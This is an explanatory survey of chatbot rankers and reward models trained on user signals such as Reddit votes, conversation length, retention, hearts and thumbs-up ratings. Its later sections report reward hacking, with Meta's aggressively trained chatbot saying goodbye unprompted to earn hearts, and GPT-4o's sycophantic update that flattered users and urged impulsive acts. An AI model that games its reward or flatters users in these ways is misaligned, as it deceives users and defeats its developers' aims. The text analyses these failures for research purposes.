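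The comparison also undermines one of DialogRPT's assumptions. Gao and colleagues treated resemblance to human replies as a requirement for a good response. This made sense when machines often wrote nonsense, but learning to recognize machine-written text helps a ranker only while its differences from human text are mostly faults. By 2022, judges preferred machine-written text to human text in several experiments. Besides WebGPT's results, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers chose their assistant's responses over professional writers' responses about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn against reading much into this. A ranker that always chose the human text would have been wrong in most of these comparisons.

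### Influence or parallel invention

The papers' reference lists contain no evidence that DialogRPT influenced these preference models, although it looks like an ancestor of them. Gao and colleagues cite neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ziegler and colleagues, who had already trained reward models on human comparisons. They took the idea of training on pairs from contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching examples from mismatched ones. Stiennon and colleagues were writing at the same time, so they could hardly have cited DialogRPT. They trace their reward model to research on ranking search results, some of which used people's clicks as training data.

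Askell and colleagues do not cite DialogRPT, although it had been out for more than a year and they used votes from the same Reddit archive. They say they followed the work on summaries and Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The Stanford researchers compare SHP with Anthropic's data and with ELI5, an older collection of Reddit answers, but they do not mention DialogRPT either. It seems that at least three groups independently decided to train rankers on pairs of Reddit comments.

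The two lines of research did share some sources. Gao and colleagues relied on Stoddard's study of popularity and quality when they designed their pairs, and the Stanford researchers thank Stoddard for pointing out how visible scores affect SHP's labels. The clicks used in the search research are also similar evidence to upvotes, since users produce both without being asked for a judgment. Learning from such behavior is therefore part of the background of RLHF, even if DialogRPT is not.

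### Votes in recent preference models

Some recent preference models are still trained on votes. *WorldPM* (2025) describes models trained on responses from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. For each post, the researchers randomly chose two responses with different net votes and labeled the one with more as preferred. They also considered how large the gap in votes should be. DialogRPT used a similar procedure five years earlier, with data from Reddit alone.

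How much Reddit votes help seems to depend on the training that comes after them. In the 2026 experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, three language models became less helpful after training on SHP, with no later stage to correct what they had learned from Reddit. Askell and colleagues first trained on votes reduced to "good" and "bad", then on judgments of the task they cared about. The models and tests were too different for a direct comparison, but the unlearning that Askell and colleagues describe is only possible if training on better judgments follows.

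## Engagement measured on a chatbot's own users

Reddit voters react to someone else's conversation. A chatbot with its own users can collect reactions from the person it is talking to, without the page position and earlier votes that distort Reddit scores.

Chatbot users rarely say what they think of a reply. Developers have instead measured engagement by whether users send another message, return the next day, or press a button, which they do only occasionally. These measures often disagree.

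### Turns per session

XiaoIce's developers measured success in conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* reports that this average rose from 5 at the launch in May 2014 to 23 in August 2016, and was still 23 in July 2018. Digital assistants averaged 1 to 3, and conversations between people averaged 9 in the developers' study. XiaoIce's higher average doesn't mean it was better company than a person, and a short session can be a success for an assistant, which may need only one exchange to set a timer.

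The developers knew that a chatbot can inflate this number by prolonging conversations with bland questions such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They therefore averaged over millions of active users for one to six months, reasoning that bored users would not return. This only partly solves the problem, because users who leave for good also drop out of later averages. If those who stay are the ones who like long chats, the average can rise while the chatbot loses users.

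The developers also counted active users, a measure that could diverge from turns per session. When they tested a new module for recognizing users' moods and intentions on the Chinese social network Weibo, turns per session did not change significantly, but active users grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Some of that growth may have had other causes, but a team that looked only at turns per session might have dropped the module.

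Data from Zo, a North American chatbot that Microsoft built on XiaoIce's technology and ran from 2016 to 2019, show a similar split. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) examined the complete logs of 2,000 of Zo's roughly one million users. The 10% of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average, and the 10% with the longest sessions had fewer sessions.

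Averaging may explain part of this pattern. A single two-hour visit gives a user a very high average, while an average over fifty visits is seldom so extreme, so one-time visitors will be common among the users with the longest average sessions. But averaging doesn't explain why frequent visitors had shorter sessions, because including more visits makes an average steadier without lowering it. The definition of a session may have contributed, since a pause of more than 30 minutes split one long session into two short ones. Brinkman and Grudin caution that their data can't show whether long conversations make people less likely to return.

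### Ratings or length

A chatbot can also ask its users for a rating. At the end of a conversation in Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize competition, users could rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like to speak with the chatbot again, but fewer than half did. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) tested whether conversation length could replace these ratings.

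Their chatbot, Alana, was a finalist. It combined several smaller bots, each of which proposed a reply, with a ranker that chose among them. In its logs, conversation length correlated only weakly with rating (0.11), so the two signals measured largely different things. Length correlated more strongly with the number of turns in which users expressed approval (0.67), which Shalyminov and colleagues considered promising. But it also correlated with the number of turns expressing disapproval (0.49). Longer conversations give users more chances to express either, so both correlations could arise even if length had nothing to do with satisfaction.

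Neither the rating nor the length of a conversation shows which reply made it good or bad. Shalyminov and colleagues gave every reply the value of its whole conversation and relied on the amount of data to average out the errors. They counted replies from conversations rated 4 or 5 as good and replies from those rated 1 or 2 as bad. For length, they compared long conversations with short ones after removing the longest 5%, partly because some users had spent very long conversations repeating themselves.

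They then collected 24,982 replies that users had followed with praise, such as "that was interesting", and paired each with a random reply. The table shows how often each ranker scored the praised reply higher. Rankers that needed training were trained on 500,000 examples.

| Ranker | Trained on length | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed formula (no training) | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Linear model | 0.742 | 0.773 |
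| Neural network | 0.824 | 0.847 |

With the same amount of data, training on ratings worked slightly better than training on conversation length. But only about half of Alana's conversations had ratings, so length provided more training data. With up to a million examples, the neural network trained on length overtook the one trained on ratings and reached 0.87.

It is less clear what the networks learned. Relevance alone probably does not explain their success, because the hand-designed formula included shared names and topics and still did no better than chance. The networks also received the name of the bot that wrote each reply. Some of Alana's bots specialized in fun facts, and users probably praised these bots more often, so a network could have scored well by learning which bots users tended to praise. This would help in choosing among Alana's bots, but not among several replies from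 one generator.

### What people find engaging

In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) varied how often a chatbot repeated itself, used specific words, stayed close to the user's last message and asked questions. They then asked the people who had talked to it what they thought.

One of their methods adds a bonus to the score of each possible next word $w$:

$$\log P(w \mid \text{context and words so far}) + \lambda f(w).$$

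For specificity, $f(w)$ is high for rare words, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the chatbot favors them. In one example, the user says they are studying law. With a weight of 0, the chatbot answers, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3, it adds a question about how long they have been studying. At 7, it claims to have majored in a "spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produces a string of rare words from several languages.

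Moderate specificity therefore improves this reply, but maximizing specificity makes it nonsensical. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between messages, so no single weight was safe for every message.

A chatbot can seem self-centered if it asks too few questions and nosy if it asks too many. See and colleagues controlled the share of replies that contained a question over a whole conversation and left the timing to the model. When they adjusted repetition, specificity and questions together, people judged the chatbot significantly more engaging. It matched a 2018 competition's winning chatbot, which had been trained on much more data.

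Asking people after every conversation is expensive, so in *Predictive Engagement* (2020), Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues trained a model to predict how engaging a single reply is. They started with conversations that people had rated from 0 to 5 and, like Shalyminov and colleagues, gave each reply the rating of its conversation. To check this shortcut, they had crowdworkers rate 297 of the replies separately. These ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the copied ones, so the shortcut loses some information but keeps a useful signal.

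Ghazarian and colleagues then compared the model's scores with people's ratings of overall quality for replies to 300 everyday messages. An older neural generator wrote one set of replies, and people wrote the other.

| Correlation with rated quality | Engagement models | Relevance model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written replies | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Human-written replies | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.14 |

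Most of the machine-written replies were off-topic, and engagement matters little when a reply doesn't answer the message. The human replies were mostly relevant, so people judged them on other grounds. This suggests that predicted engagement becomes more useful as generators improve, because more of their candidate replies make sense.

### Users' reactions as a reward

Developers can also train a chatbot to elicit the reactions they want from users. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbot models online and recorded people's conversations with them for several months. They then used the recordings to reward a reply if the user's next message sounded positive or more cheerful than before, if the conversation went on longer, or if the user typed more words.

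With the recordings, the researchers could test a new definition of the reward without collecting new conversations. They also avoided training a chatbot live on strangers' messages, which can teach it inappropriate behavior. But a model trained only on recordings can't correct its mistakes by trying words on users, as a chatbot trained live can. Their model estimated the future reward of each of 20,000 possible next words and favored the word with the highest estimate. The recordings covered only a tiny fraction of possible sentences, so many estimates were little better than guesses, and the highest was often just the most overestimated.

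Jaques and colleagues made the estimates more cautious by running the network several times with random parts switched off and using the lowest result. They also penalized the chatbot for moving away from the language model it had started from, as Stiennon and colleagues later did with summaries. If $p$ is the original model and $q$ the new one, the size of the penalty is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right].$$

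$D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the new one favors replies that the original would rarely write. In live conversations, Jaques and colleagues' method did significantly better than earlier ways of learning from recordings.

### How hard reranking and training press on a score

The same divergence measures how much reranking changes a chatbot's behavior. Suppose a chatbot draws $n$ independent candidates and sends the one with the highest score. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's possible replies that score lower than a given reply. For a single random reply, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the density is $nu^{n-1}$, so high values are more likely. The divergence is then

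$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is exact if no two replies have the same score. Otherwise the divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound. For $n = 10$,

$$D \le \log 10 - \frac{9}{10} = 2.303 - 0.9 = 1.403.$$

Since $e^{1.403}$ is about 4, a typical chosen reply is about four times as likely as it was before reranking. The bound grows slowly, from 0.64 for 4 candidates to 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

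This limits the damage a flawed score can do. Suppose a generator writes a gushing farewell in one of every 1,000 replies, and the score rates farewells above everything else. Choosing the best of ten raises their share to

$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\%.$$

Users would hardly notice. Reinforcement learning would make farewells more likely with every update. Without a penalty or an early stop, the chatbot could eventually say goodbye in almost every message. Training a chatbot on DialogRPT's score, as its developers proposed, would have removed this limit.

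Developers can also train a model on its selected replies and repeat the process. If the model learns to imitate its best-of-4 replies perfectly, choosing the best of four replies from the new model is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the original. Five rounds of selection are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024, with a divergence from the original of up to 5.9.

### Reranking for engagement at Chai

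Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behavior and used them to choose the best of four replies. The replies came from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

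A reply was labeled engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, did not press the button for a different reply, or gave it enough stars. The team collected 50 million labeled partial conversations, probably more than hired labelers could have supplied. Each tenfold increase in training examples added 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length over a chatbot without reranking, while a tenfold increase in the reward model's size added 5.

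Irvine and colleagues report that reranking raised average conversation length by up to 70% and retention, the share of users still using the app after 30 days, by more than 30%. In their detailed results, choosing among 4 replies increased length by 51%, and moving from 4 candidates to 16 added about 14%. Together these gains come to roughly 71%, which may be the source of the 70% figure.

The abstract of their paper presents the increase in retention as a result of the increase in length, but the group with the best retention had a much smaller gain in length. New users were divided among three reward models and an ordinary chatbot for 30 days:

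| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a retention rate of 10% would become 13% with the best model. The model trained on requests for another reply barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much as the model trained on continuation. The second and third retention figures are too close to tell apart because each has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

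A user who asks for another reply is complaining about one particular message. The end of a conversation is harder to interpret, because people also stop when they have to go to work or to bed. If a model is trained on continuation, the last reply before bedtime is labeled a failure even if the user liked it. Conversation length also depends on more than the content of replies. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

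Star ratings were more useful for avoiding poor replies than for finding the best ones. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict which replies would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one trained on three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%. A model trained to predict four stars had no detectable effect. The karma models were similarly better at identifying unpopular comments than popular ones.

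Choosing among four replies is mild selection, with a divergence of at most 0.64, but it had a large effect on how people used the app. The reward model lengthened conversations by about the same amount when Irvine and colleagues replaced their version of GPT-J with another. They saw keeping users engaged as the purpose of a social chatbot, and did not measure whether users were glad to have spent more time on the app.

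### Meta's "love" reactions

A chatbot that also answers factual questions and helps with writing needs to do more than keep people talking. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that such chatbots should still learn from their users, because hired annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what users want. They tested the idea on Meta AI, where users can press and hold a message and select a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets this "love" reaction.

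Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, labeled by whether the user had added a heart. They included extra examples with hearts to bring these up to 10% of the data. Because each label applies to a single reply, the model's scores are comparable across conversations, unlike DialogRPT's. They averaged the scores over 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when the versions went live. None of the ten had been optimized for hearts, so the correlation does not show that the scores would stay reliable for a chatbot trained to raise them.

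Han and colleagues then carried out that training. They repeatedly generated four replies, kept the one with the best score and trained the chatbot on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. Hearts had a weight of 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The team assigned users at random to one of these versions or to a baseline trained without hearts:

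| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training clearly increased hearts in the aggressive version. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated messages as independent even though one user may send many.

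The goodbyes were a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. Users often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The aggressive version learned to end conversations unprompted. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues didn't see this repetition in the moderate version, but both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

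Chai's continuation labels would discourage a chatbot from saying goodbye, because they mark the last reply in a conversation as a failure, whereas hearts encourage farewells. Both signals come from real users, but each also reflects where in the conversation people tend to react.

Apart from the goodbyes, replies changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it only alongside checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, which might still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving.

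Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using Meta AI. Users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the aggressive version raised the overall share by only 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise those odds by only about 0.02%. The result is good evidence that training can produce more hearts, but weak evidence that it would keep people using the product.

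### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to give users pleasing answers rather than honest ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

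OpenAI attributed only part of this to user feedback. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

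In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

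Thumbs-down data may be safer. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which matches Chai's experience with low star ratings. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may give one to a reply that solved their problem or to one that flattered them.

OpenAI's tests before the release also relied partly on users' reactions. A small group tried the new version, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. If people enjoy flattery, it will raise both the reward in training and the results of such a test, so the test isn't an independent check. Afterward, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns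 about a model's behavior block a release even when users react well.

### Who reacts and who stays

Users' reactions also overrepresent some people and purposes. On Meta AI, hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. The largest gains from training came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who gets a correct spreadsheet formula will probably close the window without adding a heart, so a chatbot trained on hearts learns little from that success.

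Measures such as conversation length and return visits include all users, but heavy users have more influence on them. Brinkman and Grudin asked panels of judges to read the logs of Zo's users and identify each person's main reason for talking to it. The table leaves out people who tried Zo only briefly.

| Main reason for talking to Zo | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
|---|---|---|
| Games and other built-in skills | 3.3 | 7.5 |
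| Ordinary conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Treating Zo as a girlfriend | 10.2 | 40.4 |

Many of the trolls were trying to embarrass Microsoft by getting Zo to say something offensive. They visited slightly more often and stayed slightly longer than people who came for ordinary conversation. Some abusive users kept cursing at Zo even after it had stopped responding. Training a model to maximize engagement would have meant treating these sessions as successes.

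Users who treated Zo as a friend or girlfriend were high on both measures and together made up about 7% of interested users. Many in the friendship group seemed to be young people who felt lonely or were bullied by their peers. Some reacted very badly when Zo contradicted itself or seemed unkind. Brinkman and Grudin saw both a possible benefit and a serious risk in a companion that is always available. The logs do not show whether Zo helped these users or replaced people who could have helped them more.

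This makes it hard to use behavior as evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*. They have one advantage over ratings, which is that returning to a chatbot every day takes time a person could spend on something else, while giving it five stars takes almost none. But people also return to things they would rather give up, and a log of visits looks the same whether or not they would rather stop.

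XiaoIce's developers treated long conversations as a sign of success, and reported one that lasted 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. They also set a 30-minute timeout on each session to make users take breaks for their health.
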